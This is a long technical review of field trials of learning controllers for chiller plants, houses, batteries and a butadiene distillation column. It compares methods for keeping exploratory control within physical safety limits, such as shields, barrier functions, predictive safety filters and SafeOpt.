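The software kept each setting between a minimum and a maximum based on past operation, and limited the size of each change (Δ) because large, sudden changes can wear out the hardware. The combinations of settings were still new. The old controllers had kept conditions on the floor so steady that their records contained too few combinations to learn from.

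Three hours contain only 360 steps of 30 seconds, but this was enough because the model was simple and the floor layout was repetitive. Each prediction was a weighted sum of recent nearby readings and settings, the server load, and the temperature of the incoming water. Parts of the floor with the same layout shared weights, so 50 such parts would provide 50 examples per step.

After exploring, the controller used the model for MPC, replanning every 30 seconds. It also kept learning, but only from readings that differed from its predictions by more than twice the usual error. Otherwise, data from long periods of steady operation would have outweighed the more informative readings.

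The team tested whether the random moves had been worthwhile by training the same kind of model on three datasets and letting each version control the floor's cooling for about a day. The costs below include fan power and water use, in arbitrary units, for periods when temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

| Training data | Length | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Random exploration | 3 hours | 110.2 |
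| Records from the old controllers | 1 week | 117.9 |
| A controller that always took the action it considered best | 3 hours | 140.4 |

Three hours of exploration therefore produced a better controller than 56 times as much ordinary data. The ranking was the same at high and low server loads, and with warmer and cooler incoming water. The advantage over the old records is less certain than the table suggests, because average costs over the whole test were almost equal (115.9 and 116.6), although the version trained on old records also spent less time close to its targets. The poor result in the last row shows that controlling a plant does not by itself produce useful data if the controller never tries actions it considers second best.

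The team also ran its controller for a day with the same targets as the old controllers and compared the result with a week of their operation. The new controller cost 6% less to run, and about 9% less when it could directly control the temperature in front of the servers. These savings cover only the server floor, and the test was short. When the water was cool and the load was low, the old controllers did better by the team's own cost measure. The time saved in setting up the controls may matter more, since configuring a new floor usually takes weeks.

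### How the Google and Trane controller chose its settings

The Google and Trane trials took place at two commercial chiller plants. One cooled several buildings on a university campus, and the other served a complex with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

The software retrained ten neural networks every day on the data collected so far. The networks had the same design but started with different random weights and received the data in different orders. Each network used 50 readings and 12 settings to predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. It also predicted the highest or lowest value that each of the 24 readings with limits would reach.

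The controller then had about a minute to choose an action:

1. It generated combinations of settings. Trying just four values of each continuous setting would give around ten million combinations, so the software built them up one setting at a time and dropped those that broke an action limit. It kept at most 100,000, most of them close to the current settings.
2. For each combination, it calculated the average and the spread (standard deviation) of the ten networks' predictions. For an upper limit, the combination stayed in the running only if

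   average predicted reading + α × spread ≤ limit

3. In 95% of decisions, it chose the remaining combination with the lowest

   average predicted energy + α × spread

4. In the other 5%, it explored by choosing at random among the remaining combinations, with probabilities proportional to

   exp[β × (α × spread − average predicted energy)]

The engineers set α to 1. Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45°F and the networks predict 44.6°F on average. The combination passes if the spread is 0.3°F and fails if it is 0.6°F.

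The controller penalises uncertainty about a combination's power use in normal operation but rewards it when exploring. Suppose it predicts that combination A will use 300 kilowatts, with a spread of 5, and that combination B will use 298, with a spread of 20. In normal operation, it adds the spread to the prediction and chooses A, because 305 is lower than 318. When exploring, it subtracts the prediction from the spread and is more likely to choose B, because −278 is higher than −295. Trying B would show whether its average power use is really lower.

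This rule can fail because the spread measures how much the networks' predictions differ, which may be very different from how wrong they are. If the old records make a setting look irrelevant, all ten networks may wrongly predict that it has no effect, and the spread will be small. Exploration is supposed to correct such errors, but it makes up 5% of decisions, or about 14 actions for each day the controller is in charge.

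The engineers wrote rules for how many chillers to run, based on expert advice and past data, because the two-hour limit on switching chillers was far longer than the 15 minutes the networks could predict. The learned part chose the remaining settings and looked only three steps ahead. It was therefore much closer to the old supervisory rules than the term "reinforcement learning" might suggest, and some of the plant's most important decisions still followed rules written by hand.

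### Savings of 9% and 13%

Each plant alternated daily between the learning controller and Trane's rules for three months. The team discarded the two hours after every switch to reduce carryover between controllers. It then grouped the remaining hours by outdoor temperature and cooling load, compared the two controllers within each group, and averaged the differences, weighted by the time spent in each group. The savings were 9% at one plant and 13% at the other.

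This is one of the better tests on record, partly because Trane had tuned its own rules before the learning controller was compared with them. Both controllers kept water temperatures and other readings within their limits most of the time, at similar rates.

The savings may not hold for a whole year. The tests ran as the weather changed between warm and cool, and the controller saved more when the weather was cool and the load was low. At high loads, the machines run close to full capacity, which leaves less to optimise. The savings also grew during the test, possibly because the controller was learning. Luo and colleagues note that software fixes could also explain the growth, as could autumn weather that left more room for improvement.

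Some of the gain had a clear physical explanation. The controller often kept the water that carries heat away from the chillers colder than the old rules did. This used more power in the cooling towers but saved more in the chillers. The old rules kept the target temperature for this water fixed, so an engineer might have achieved part of the same saving by adjusting it for the weather.

The controller also learned to compensate for faulty thermometers. In some cases, a chiller's own thermometer read 2°F higher than the one in the shared supply pipe, so the controller set the chiller to 47°F to get water at 45°F, the highest temperature allowed. This saved energy, but if somebody recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, the same setpoint would produce water 2°F above the limit until the controller adapted or an engineer stepped in.

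### Missing effects and impossible limits

The engineers had caught their early models ignoring the controller's settings by changing one setting at a time. They turned this check into a score by collecting a few dozen relationships that experts and past data supported, such as the extra energy used by running too many chillers at low load:

test score = average of (|predicted change − expected change| ÷ typical size of that change)

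A lower score was better, and the score became the main criterion for installing a new model. Giving each prediction only the inputs it needed improved the score considerably.

Even then, the model could not learn how the number of condenser-water pumps affected energy use, although these pumps use a lot of power. The team then trained only on data from periods when the learning controller was in charge, discarding about ten times as much data recorded under the old rules. Luo and colleagues suspected that the settings in the discarded data moved together too closely for the model to separate their effects. The server-floor experiment supports the idea that a little varied data can be better than a lot of repetitive data, but nobody tested this on these plants.

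The limits caused a different problem, because facility managers can usually recognise an unacceptable situation but had never had to write down every limit as a formula. Some of the 59 limits on actions and 24 limits on future readings contradicted each other, which left the controller with no permitted action. The plant then went back to its old hand-written rules while the engineers and Trane worked out which limits were in conflict. The engineers also found cases where the old rules took actions that the limits forbade the learning controller to take, and Trane agreed to relax the limits. A limit can be too strict for years without anyone noticing, because the old rules never had to obey it.

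Luo and colleagues also found stuck sensors, physically impossible readings, and measurements in different units from the limits that applied to them. Automatic checks caught many of these faults. Engineers found others only when they watched the controller closely or investigated why the plant had removed it from control. A checklist from the first site made the work much quicker at the second.

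The team could not determine which of its fixes had helped. Each plant was unique and its condition kept changing, so comparing two versions of the controller would have required running both for long enough to cover similar weather and loads. The paper lists eight main fixes, and testing them one after another for three months each would take two years. In that time, sensors would drift and staff would probably clean a chiller, which would also change the results. A team that wants to repeat the result therefore has to copy all eight fixes or guess which ones it can leave out.

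### Learning overnight in a conference room

Chen and colleagues reduced the amount of data they needed by giving their controller, Gnu-RL, very little to learn. It controlled the flow of cool air to a 20-square-metre conference room in Pittsburgh. Gnu-RL uses an MPC planner with a simple model:

next temperature = A × temperature + B × airflow + D × (outdoor temperature, supply-air temperature and occupancy)

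Occupancy has two inputs, one for whether the room is in use and one for the number of people, so the model has six adjustable numbers, compared with thousands in a typical neural network.

Before the trial, Gnu-RL learned to imitate the old controller from 20 days of records in summer 2017. The team picked days when the old controller had kept the temperature reasonably close to its target. Training reduced a combination of two errors:

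0.1 × (error in next temperature)² + (difference from the old controller's airflow)²

Gnu-RL then controlled the room from 5 to 25 June 2019. Every 15 minutes, it chose an airflow at random from a narrow range around the value it had planned. Each midnight, it updated its model to make airflows that had led to better results more likely, with a limit on how much each update could change the policy. It took about 2,000 steps over the three weeks.

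On 10 June, the controller cooled the room before meetings but overshot the target. A week later it cooled too little, and by 24 June it tracked the target fairly well. The initial overshoot surprised the team because they could not have predicted it from the errors in the imitation stage.

Corrected for outdoor temperature, cooling demand under Gnu-RL was 16.7% lower than under the old controller in June 2017 and 2018. The typical temperature error while the room was in use fell from about 2.5°F to 1.0°F. Learning probably explains only part of the drop in demand. The old controller cooled the room from 6 am to 10 pm whether or not anyone was there, while Gnu-RL had the booking calendar and a sensor that counted people. A simple rule using the same information could have avoided cooling an empty room.

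A simulation in the same paper gives better evidence for learning from results. It compared Gnu-RL with a version that updated its model only to predict temperatures more accurately. That version predicted temperatures better but kept the building less comfortable, with an estimated 18.8% of occupants dissatisfied, compared with 9.6% under Gnu-RL.

### A month in an occupied house

In early 2025, Mulayim and colleagues tried a similar method in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana, heated by a heat pump with electric backup. They had planned to use Gnu-RL, but practical limitations made it unworkable, so they modified it to create Ibex-RL. The numbers in Ibex-RL's model represent physical properties such as insulation and stored heat. Ibex-RL also learns the balance between comfort and energy use, which engineers had to set by hand in Gnu-RL.

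Ibex-RL set the thermostat every hour from 23 January to 23 February and normally updated itself at midnight, using only 24 new data points. The team compared it with conventional MPC and normal thermostat operation, both recorded in the same house two winters earlier.

| Measure | Normal operation | MPC | Ibex-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average indoor temperature (°C) | 19.9 | 19.1 | 18.3 |
| Estimated share of people dissatisfied (%) | 7.3 | 9.9 | 13.5 |
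| Energy saving, adjusted for outdoor temperature (%) | – | 18.1 | 20.9 |
| Energy saving, adjusted for indoor–outdoor difference (%) | – | 11.3 | 8.0 |

The 20.9% saving has a 95% confidence interval of 2.6% to 38.3%. More than half of it came from keeping the house colder, as the last row shows. The remaining 8% came from using the heating more efficiently, partly by avoiding the expensive backup heater. The differences between Ibex-RL and MPC were too small to tell from this trial which saved more.

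The occupants reported discomfort three times. The first report came on the second day, after Ibex-RL had let the house get quite cold. Ibex-RL had updated itself every two hours on the first day instead of once a night, and it quickly began to put more weight on comfort. The other two reports came in mid-February, when the house was at 18°C, the temperature the occupants had scheduled. A separate safety rule prevented the controller from setting the thermostat below 17°C.

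Some of what Ibex-RL learned was clearly wrong. By the end of the month, its model implied that sunshine cooled the house, and it had stopped penalizing the heat pump's electricity use. Most of its parameters were still changing when the trial ended. Mulayim and colleagues give three likely reasons. First, Ibex-RL never explored. Second, its training records came from a period when the thermostat setting was mostly constant. Third, it planned how much power the heating should use but could only send the thermostat a target temperature. The thermostat followed that target using its own sensor in a different place, so the heating often used a different amount of power than planned.

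Communication and measurement failures interrupted the trial five times, for a total of about a week. A lost command can harm a learning controller even after the connection returns. If the log records that the thermostat moved to 21°C when the command never arrived, the controller will learn from an event that did not happen. The team recommends reading the setting back from the thermostat and discarding the data if the setting does not match the command.

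Mulayim and colleagues estimate that installing Ibex-RL in another house would take six days of engineering work, compared with nine for their version of MPC. Even one day could cost more than $1,000, as much as a typical home would save on energy in several years.

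## What can keep exploration within safe limits?

The Google and Trane controller had to respect 83 limits, but some of the plants' readings still left their limits at times. People in the Indiana house still felt cold even though the thermostat could not go below 17°C. *Safe Control and Learning Using Generalized Action Governor* (2022) points out that trial actions can push a system past its limits even when the policy they depart from is safe. Engineers therefore put a component between the policy and the equipment that can change or refuse a command. How much protection this gives depends on what "safe" means, and researchers use the word for three different guarantees.

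### Safe on average, safe with high probability, safe for certain

The weakest guarantee limits violations on average. A constrained Markov decision process is the usual RL problem with an added cost c, for example 1 for every step outside a limit, and a budget d. The task is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward for which

expected value of (c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …) ≤ d

A limit on the average rate of violations can still permit a severe failure. Suppose a heating controller may violate its constraints 1% of the time. One policy could let the water run slightly cool for 14 minutes every day, while another could leave the building without heat for three and a half days in January and commit no other violations all year. Both would stay within the limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems that act on physical equipment, concludes that limits on expected cost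 cannot guarantee that any individual action is safe.

A chance constraint is stricter. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, write it as

probability (every state and every action stays within its limits, at all times) ≥ p

A high chance of staying within limits at each step does not ensure that a controller stays within them at all times. Suppose the chance is 99.9% at each five-minute step and the steps are independent. A day has 288 steps, so the chance of staying within limits all day is 0.999²⁸⁸, or about 75%, and the controller breaks a limit on about one day in four.

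The strongest guarantee uses an invariant safe set, a group of states that the plant never has to leave. A set S, all of it within the limits, is invariant if

for every state x in S, some permitted action u keeps the next state f(x, u, w) in S, whatever the disturbance w

Here f is the model of the plant, and w can take any value within stated bounds. If the plant starts in S and the controller always picks such an action, the plant never violates its limits. The guarantee fails only if the model or the bounds are wrong.

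Computing the largest such set exactly is infeasible for a big plant. With 100 possible values for each reading, three readings give a million combinations, and the 50 readings of the Google and Trane controller give 10¹⁰⁰. Researchers therefore approximate the set. In *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings*, Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a simulated home and then calculated that it would keep the home within its temperature limits with 2.003°C to spare. That guarantee covers only the simulated home, and nobody knows the difference between a simulator and a real house to a thousandth of a degree, or usually even to half a degree.

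Luo and colleagues considered both a budget or penalty for violations and a strict safety guarantee for the real chiller plants, but could use neither. A budget or penalty requires a number, which they found very hard to get from the facility managers. Strictly guaranteeing that future readings would stay within limits turned out to be impossible. They settled for a controller that respects the limits if its predictions are correct, with manual adjustments when they were not.

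### How early a filter has to act

A hot-water tank shows what a guarantee requires in practice. Suppose the tank holds 10 cubic metres, and the water must not fall below 65°C. As an experiment, a learning controller switches off a boiler, and the heating network now draws 100 kW more than the remaining equipment supplies. The water weighs about 10,000 kg, and each kilogram gives up 4.19 kJ for every degree it cools, so

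cooling rate = 100 kJ per second ÷ (10,000 × 4.19 kJ per degree) ≈ 0.14 K a minute

The backup boiler takes ten minutes to start, and the tank loses 1.4 K in that time. If the protective software waits until the water reaches 65°C, the water will fall to 63.6°C. It has to act at 66.4°C. If the shortfall might be 30% larger, it has to act with 1.9 K to spare, at 66.9°C. In general,

margin = largest shortfall × time to respond ÷ (mass of water × heat capacity)

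Responding takes longer than starting the boiler, because software that checks the tank every three minutes may notice the problem three minutes late. This delay raises the margin to 2.4 K, and a thermometer that can read half a degree too high raises it to 2.9 K. The backup must also be able to supply at least 130 kW, or the tank will keep cooling after the backup starts.

The safe set depends on the state of the backup as well as the temperature. At 66°C, the tank is safe if the backup will deliver heat in two minutes but unsafe if nobody has started it.

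### Limits on commands, and shields

The simplest protection restricts the command and ignores the state of the plant. Engineers set a lowest and highest value for each setting, and often a largest step:

new command = old command + proposed change, cut off at ±Δ

To set fixed limits on a controller's actions, operators need to know only which settings and jumps are harmless in all conditions. Such limits have the longest field record of any method here, and most of the live trials used them in some form. The hotel controller, still in shadow mode, may move a valve by at most ten percentage points every five minutes. Limits of this kind can leave plenty of room for learning. On Google's server floor, three hours of random moves within them produced a good model.

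Limits on commands would not protect the tank, because "off" is a normal setting for a boiler. Even the minimum thermostat setting in the Indiana house was only a limit on a command. Mulayim and colleagues credit it with keeping the house from ever reaching an unsafe temperature, but a thermostat set to 17°C keeps a house at 17°C only if the heat pump can supply enough heat.

A shield takes the state into account. It is a table of the actions that are permitted in each state, and engineers can compute it before the controller starts:

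1. Divide the plant's possible conditions into a finite number of states, and mark the unsafe ones.
2. Mark every other state from which no action is certain to avoid the marked states.
3. Repeat until there is nothing left to mark.
4. In each unmarked state, forbid any action that could lead to a marked one.

For the tank, this procedure would mark "66°C, backup off" as unsafe, although the water is still a degree above its lower limit. Engineers need a list of every possible outcome of each action, but not their probabilities.

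The three-hour minimum run for Darmstadt's heat and power units is the simplest kind of rule related to a shield. It needed only a clock and worked on real equipment, but it did not include a prediction of how the tanks would behave.

### Filters that calculate the nearest safe command

A safety filter checks each command while the plant is running. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) describes the usual filter as a switch that passes the proposed command if the safety margin is above a minimum and otherwise replaces it with a fallback. More refined filters look for the permitted command closest to the proposed one.

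One way to do this is with a control barrier function, b(x), which is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. For the tank, b is the temperature minus 65°C. The usual version assumes that the plant's rate of change has a known form,

rate of change of x = f(x) + G(x) × u

and finds the command u closest to the proposal for which

rate of change of b ≥ −κ × b

The plant may approach its limit quickly when it is far away, but must slow down as it gets closer. With κ = 0.1 per minute, the tank may cool by 0.3 K a minute when it is 3 K above the limit, but only by 0.14 K a minute at 1.4 K. The filter therefore calls for backup heat at 1.4 K, when it is needed.

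This works only because κ, at 0.1 per minute, is one divided by the boiler's ten-minute delay. With κ = 0.2, the filter would not intervene until 0.7 K, which is too late. The formula assumes that commands take effect immediately, so an engineer who forgets the delay will have a proof of safety, but the tank will still get too cold.

Wabersich and Zeilinger's predictive safety filter deals with delays by planning. It works like this:

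1. The policy proposes a command.
2. The filter looks for a plan, several steps long, that opens as close to the proposal as possible. The plan must stay within all limits and end in a small set of states where a known controller can keep the plant safe indefinitely.
3. If it finds one, it sends the opening command and stores the rest as a backup plan.
4. If it finds none at a later step, it falls back on a shorter plan. One always exists, because the remainder of the stored plan still works.
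5. If the steps run out, the plant has reached the safe final states, and the known controller takes over.

When the model's predictions are uncertain, the filter tightens the limits for later steps, because the real plant may drift further from the prediction. For the tank, the filter would let the policy switch off the boiler at 70°C, because there would still be time to start the backup at the next step, but it would not allow this at 66.5°C.

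This kind of filter can work with any learning algorithm, and it only has to keep the plant safe, not control it well. To use one, engineers need a model with a reliable estimate of its errors, a controller that is safe in the final states, and a starting point from which a safe plan exists.

Wabersich and Zeilinger tested their filter on a simulated pendulum. *Verifiable Model-Free Safety Filters via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a filter that does not need a model while it runs, and tested it on three simulated systems, including four linked water tanks. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Building Heating Control and Demand-side Flexibility* (2026) uses the measured room temperature and the electricity price to correct heating commands, without a building model. This method was also tested in simulation, so the evidence for it still depends on a model. The paper describes safe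 RL for managing energy in buildings as largely unexplored.

### SafeOpt and the missing constant

Safe Bayesian optimisation suits a smaller job: tuning a few numbers in an existing controller. The best-known algorithm, SafeOpt, begins with some settings that engineers already know to be safe. After each trial it updates a statistical model that gives, for every setting x, a predicted performance μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). It may then try any setting for which

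μ(x) − β × σ(x) ≥ h

where h is the lowest acceptable performance. Each trial reduces the uncertainty about similar settings, so the safe region grows outward from where it started. With the right β, the guarantee is a chance constraint: with a probability chosen in advance, the true performance is never below the calculated lower bound, for any setting at any time.

In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation replaced the correct β with a convenient constant, usually 2, so the proof no longer applies. In their numerical experiments, such shortcuts led to clear violations of the bounds. Calculating a valid β requires a limit on a norm that measures how irregular the unknown function is, and they know of no way to derive that limit from ordinary engineering knowledge.

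They suggest using a bound that engineers can actually estimate, the largest effect that a change in the setting could have. A new setting is then safe to try if

measured performance − largest measurement error − L × (distance from the tested setting) ≥ h

Suppose a building's coldest room must stay above 19°C, and it reached 20.5°C with heating water at 50°C. The thermometer is accurate to within 0.2 K, and each 1 K drop in water temperature cools the room by at most 0.3 K. The controller can safely lower the water temperature by (20.5 − 0.2 − 19) ÷ 0.3, or 4.3 K. This holds only for the same weather, so a result from a mild day would not justify the same setting in a frost.

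Researchers have run SafeOpt on real hardware, including the precision motion system in *Efficient safe learning for controller tuning with experimental validation* (2023). Evidence from buildings is weaker. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for Complex Control Systems via Additive Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists room-temperature control among the uses of SafeOpt's variants, but the room study, *Safe Contextual Bayesian Optimization for Sustainable Room Temperature PID Control Tuning* (Fiducioso, Curi and colleagues, 2019), used a Siemens simulator with real weather data from Zug, Switzerland. Fiducioso and colleagues described their method as provably safe, although they set β to 2 because that performed best, the shortcut that Fiedler and colleagues warn about.

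### Handing control back

Returning control to the existing controller is the most common protection in live trials and was one of Google's eight safeguards. It requires little new engineering, but someone has to decide when to switch back.

In Darmstadt, the old rules took over when the temperature in the middle of the passive tank left the range of 45 to 85°C during production, and the learned policy resumed automatically once it returned. This limits how long a violation lasts but doesn't prevent it, because the handover happens only after the limit has been broken. The range was also so wide that the policy could miss the network's 70°C supply target by a long way without triggering a handover. Lademann and colleagues think live learning is feasible on this network, but say it first needs methods for safe exploration.

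An earlier trigger gives more protection but interrupts the learning controller more often. The tank calculation gives the right threshold when the incumbent's response is known. That response can be slower than expected if the learning controller has left the plant in a condition that never arose under the incumbent, such as an empty storage tank on a cold morning.

### A safety filter on four houses

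*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning, model predictive control* (Ruddick, Ceusters and colleagues, 2024) reports the best live test, run in Belgium. The researchers built the electrical systems of four houses, each with a real battery, solar panels and grid connection. Electric heaters stood in for the household's appliances and a charging car. The researchers tested four controllers: simple rules, MPC, a decision tree trained in a simulator, and an RL policy that kept learning while it ran. They rotated the controllers between houses every afternoon until each had run every house on twelve days.

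The controllers chose battery and car-charging power every 15 minutes. Every five seconds, a safety filter looked for the smallest correction that kept

−limit ≤ solar power + battery power − household load − car charging ≤ limit

The 9.2 kW limit protected the main circuit breaker. If a very large correction was needed, the filter switched to a fallback that charged the car as fast as the limit allowed and used the battery only to balance the house's own supply and demand.

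Then the main breaker of one house tripped anyway. The filter counted only active power, the part that does useful work, but the heaters' dimmers also drew reactive power, which flows back and forth and still loads the breaker. The breaker has to carry

apparent power = √(active power² + reactive power²)

Halfway through the experiment, the team corrected the formula to include reactive power. The real limit was about 8.7 kW, so the filter had been enforcing a limit about half a kilowatt too high.

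The batteries also had rules that the manufacturers had not documented. One lost 500 watts of output when its charge fell to 10%. Another could keep discharging below 10%, but if it stopped, it would not start again until it had recharged above that level. The filter treated unavailable battery power as available, and sometimes failed to intervene. Other errors came from measuring devices whose clocks were out of sync, and from heaters that drew 150–200 watts more or less than expected.

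Over the whole test, the RL policy exceeded the 9.2 kW limit by 594 watt-hours, out of 992 kilowatt-hours drawn from the grid. The simple rules exceeded it by 408 watt-hours, and the decision tree by only 27, probably because it charged the cars more slowly. The filter therefore kept the violations of a policy that was still exploring to about one and a half times those of the simple rules, which had the same filter. That is a good result, but the filter only kept violations low on average, while its equations suggest they should never happen.

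Electricity cost 25.5% more under the RL policy than under the others, whose costs were within 0.6% of each other. The RL policy had only 1,152 decisions per house to learn from, and its results improved in three of the four houses. Ruddick and colleagues estimate that if it took two years to match MPC, learning would cost about €334 per house. They consider this reasonable next to the cost of engineering an MPC controller, but the estimate assumes steady improvement over two years, and the trial lasted twelve days.

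### Does a guarantee need the model that nobody has?

Engineers experiment on live equipment because they have no faithful simulator, yet every guarantee above relies on a model of some kind. One could object that if they had a model good enough to prove exploration safe, they could train the policy in it and skip the exploration.

This is too pessimistic, because a model that is far too crude to train on can still be good enough to keep the tank warm. Saving energy requires a model detailed enough to predict how the available options compare. But engineers can keep the tank warm if they know only a mass, a start-up time and an upper limit on the shortfall, which they can get by adding up the ratings of everything connected to the network. A 30% uncertainty in the shortfall requires half a degree of extra margin.

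Engineers can also improve a rough model while the system is running. *Learning Safety Filters for Unknown Discrete-Time Linear Systems* (2021) describes a filter that estimates the plant's behaviour while controlling it and allows for errors in the current estimate. The method still relies on the assumption that the plant is linear and the disturbances are normally distributed around zero.

The existing controller also helps, because it has usually run the plant for years, which is evidence of safety that no simulator can provide. Mulayim and colleagues started their controller as an imitation of the old one for this reason, and Fiducioso and colleagues began their search at the settings Siemens already used. Finally, most heating and cooling equipment responds slowly. If a mistake takes ten minutes to matter, software or even a person has time to correct it.

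Together, these points are a good answer for supervisory control of large thermal systems, where most trials have taken place. The answer can fail in several ways elsewhere.

**Fast dynamics.** With a 100-litre tank, the same 100 kW shortfall would cool the water by 14 K a minute, and no practical margin could cover a ten-minute delay. Electrical systems change even faster. In the Belgian houses, where the circuit breaker was the final safeguard, one battery took 35–40 seconds to settle after a command, but a cloud could cut solar power much sooner.

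**Delayed damage.** Frequent starts wear out a machine over years without breaking a limit on any single day. A trial of a few months cannot show whether a policy shortens the life of a machine built to last twenty years. Luo and colleagues had to balance the chillers' running hours over several weeks. They did not let the learning controller choose the order in which the chillers switched on, because it would have had to predict weeks ahead.

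The people in the Indiana house complained of discomfort even when the house was at the temperature they had scheduled. No sensor measured this, so the team learned about it from a survey it had given the occupants.

Sensor errors can hide a safety violation. A thermometer that reads 1.5 K too high uses up the tank's whole 1.4 K margin, and the log will show no violation. A single thermometer can also be misleading even when it is accurate. If the hot water sits in the top third of the tank and supplies the whole shortfall, it cools three times as fast as the calculation assumes. *Physical AI* lists up-to-date measurements with justified error bounds among a filter's requirements, and these are expensive in a plant with few instruments.

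A filter can enforce only the limits on its list, so it can't enforce undocumented ones like the battery rules. A limit can also be listed in the wrong form, as with the breaker. One temperature limit at the Google and Trane sites depended on six other quantities, some measured and some chosen by the facility manager, and any of them could change over time.

The incumbent controller is not always safe either. In Belgium, the simple rules triggered the safety filter more often than any other controller. They emptied the battery early, so the battery and the car had to charge at the same time late in the test day. Years of tolerable operation don't prove that an incumbent respects every limit.

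### The price in lost learning

A safety margin reduces performance even when nothing goes wrong. Keeping 1.9 K in reserve leaves about 22 kWh of the tank's heat permanently unused. If the tank's temperature normally varies by 20 K, that is almost a tenth of the storage that a planning controller relies on to take advantage of changing prices.

Experiments also take longer when the controller is limited to smaller moves. If a filter halves the size of the permitted moves, the controller needs four times as many readings for the same precision, so an eight-hour valve experiment would take about 33 hours.

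Starting from an imitation of the existing controller has a similar drawback. Mulayim and colleagues explain that an accurate model requires data from disturbances outside normal operation, but that adding such data to the training set would have made the existing controller harder to imitate. They chose imitation because it was a safe start, knowing that the model they installed was imperfect.

Fiducioso and colleagues found that SafeOpt explored too slowly for their controller, which tried one pair of settings a day and so had only 145 trials in a 145-day heating season. SafeOpt deliberately uses some trials to enlarge the safe region, and this took so long that performance was still poor at the end of the season. They replaced that rule with one that always tries the most promising settings in the safe region. The new rule can get stuck, but here the safe region grew anyway and included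 the best settings after 25 days.

Safety limits improved the result in this simulation. The safe version cut a combined score for comfort, energy use and valve wear by 32% compared with the existing settings, while the same method without safety limits cut it by 28%. The unrestricted search spent its early days on settings worse than the existing ones, and the best settings were within the safe region. When the best settings lie outside that region, the limits will make the result worse.

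A penalty for unsafe proposals can make a controller more cautious than its filter requires. In Belgium, the reward fell by €1 whenever the filter predicted that a proposal would break a limit. That penalty is more than 20 times the cost of electricity in an average quarter-hour, so it strongly encourages the controller to stay far from the limit, even if the cheapest operation is right next to it.

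A filter also prevents the plant from producing evidence that a limit is too strict. If the tank never falls below 66.9°C, its records cannot show whether the backup would have started in six minutes instead of ten, or whether the shortfall ever comes near 130 kW. Engineers can find out by timing the boiler separately or by starting it before the experiment. With the backup already warm, the tank needs much less margin, and the controller can try settings that the filter would otherwise block, though this uses some extra fuel.

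## How have industrial plants put learned controllers in charge?

Since 2022, a policy trained by trial and error in a simulator has controlled two valves on a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. Engineers and operators spent months checking the trained policy before it could move a valve. Almost everything published about the project comes from Yokogawa, which sells the software, and its customer ENEOS Materials, which belonged to the chemical company JSR until April 2022.

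### The job nobody had managed to automate

A distillation column separates liquids by boiling them. Butadiene boils at nearly the same temperature as the hydrocarbons mixed with it, so separating them takes a lot of heat and steady conditions. Recovered waste heat supplies part of the heat, and steam supplies the rest. Using more waste heat saves steam, but a change in heating also changes how fast the liquid boils, which disturbs the level of liquid in the column:

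rate of change of level = (liquid flowing in − liquid boiled off − liquid drawn off) ÷ cross-section of the column

When the level fluctuates, the quality of the butadiene can suffer. Rain and snow make control harder, because a sudden change in air temperature upsets the balance.

*How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa, reports a talk that Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at ENEOS Materials, gave at Yokogawa's 2026 user conference. Sakura said that operators used to adjust the two valves about every 15 minutes. Plant staff interviewed for Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* had tried to automate the valves with the ordinary control system and with advanced process control, which uses a model to choose setpoints. Neither worked, so the operators kept adjusting them by hand.

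### How the algorithm learns

The policy comes from Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), an algorithm that Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. It is based on a method for training robots with many joints. Each part of the name refers to a way of learning from fewer trials.

Dynamic policy programming is the learning rule. Many RL methods switch at once to whichever action currently looks best, whereas this one shifts its preferences gradually:

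new probability of an action ∝ old probability × exp(η × estimated value of the action)

where η sets the size of the shift. Suppose the policy is equally likely to open a valve slightly or leave it alone, η is 0.5, and a batch of noisy data makes opening look better by 1. The probability of opening rises from 50% to 62%. If the next batch makes opening look worse by 1, the probability goes back to 50%. A rule that always chose the apparent best would have swung from always opening the valve to never opening it.

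A "factorial" policy chooses each valve's move separately. If every valve has five possible moves, ten valves have almost ten million combinations, but a factorial policy has only 50 options to compare. This makes little difference on a column with two valves, which has only 25 combinations, but it matters for whole plants. The policy may then miss moves that help only in combination.

A kernel is a measure of similarity. The algorithm estimates how good a new situation is from situations it has already seen:

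estimated value = sum of (weight × similarity to a stored example)

These comparisons become slow as examples accumulate. *Scalable reinforcement learning for plant-wide control of vinyl acetate monomer process* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2020) therefore tests a close variant of the algorithm with a faster approximation. The tests used a commercial simulator of a plant that makes vinyl acetate, an ingredient of paints and glues. The policy learned to increase production without a model of the plant, and performed about as well as a state-of-the-art controller that had one. An engineer who already has a good model-based controller would gain little by switching.

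Yokogawa's main selling point for its algorithm is how quickly it learns. *AI Technology Autonomously Optimizes Complex Chemical Processes* (2025), an article in the trade magazine Chemical Processing, reports that the algorithm learns a control strategy in just 30 trials. Each trial is presumably a whole run of the simulated plant with many decisions, so the number isn't comparable with the millions of steps that other methods need.

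It also leaves out the work of tuning the algorithm's own parameters. *Alleviating parameter-tuning burden in reinforcement learning for large-scale process control*, a later paper from the same line of research, points out that this tuning is itself trial and error and takes up much of the time spent on getting RL to work. It proposes more cautious updates that keep improving the policy even when those parameters are poorly chosen, and tests them on the simulated vinyl acetate plant.

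Safety and validation, rather than learning speed, probably limit adoption. In the magazine's interview, Yokogawa's Karthik Gopalakrishnan estimates that a deployment takes one to two years, most of it for these reasons.

### Eighteen months from simulator to valve

The Yokkaichi project began in August 2020 with a subsidy from Japan's industry ministry. Yokogawa (2022) says its engineers built the simulated plant from design information, while Sakura says the team used real plant data. Both may be true, since engineers often build a model from the design and then tune it to measurements.

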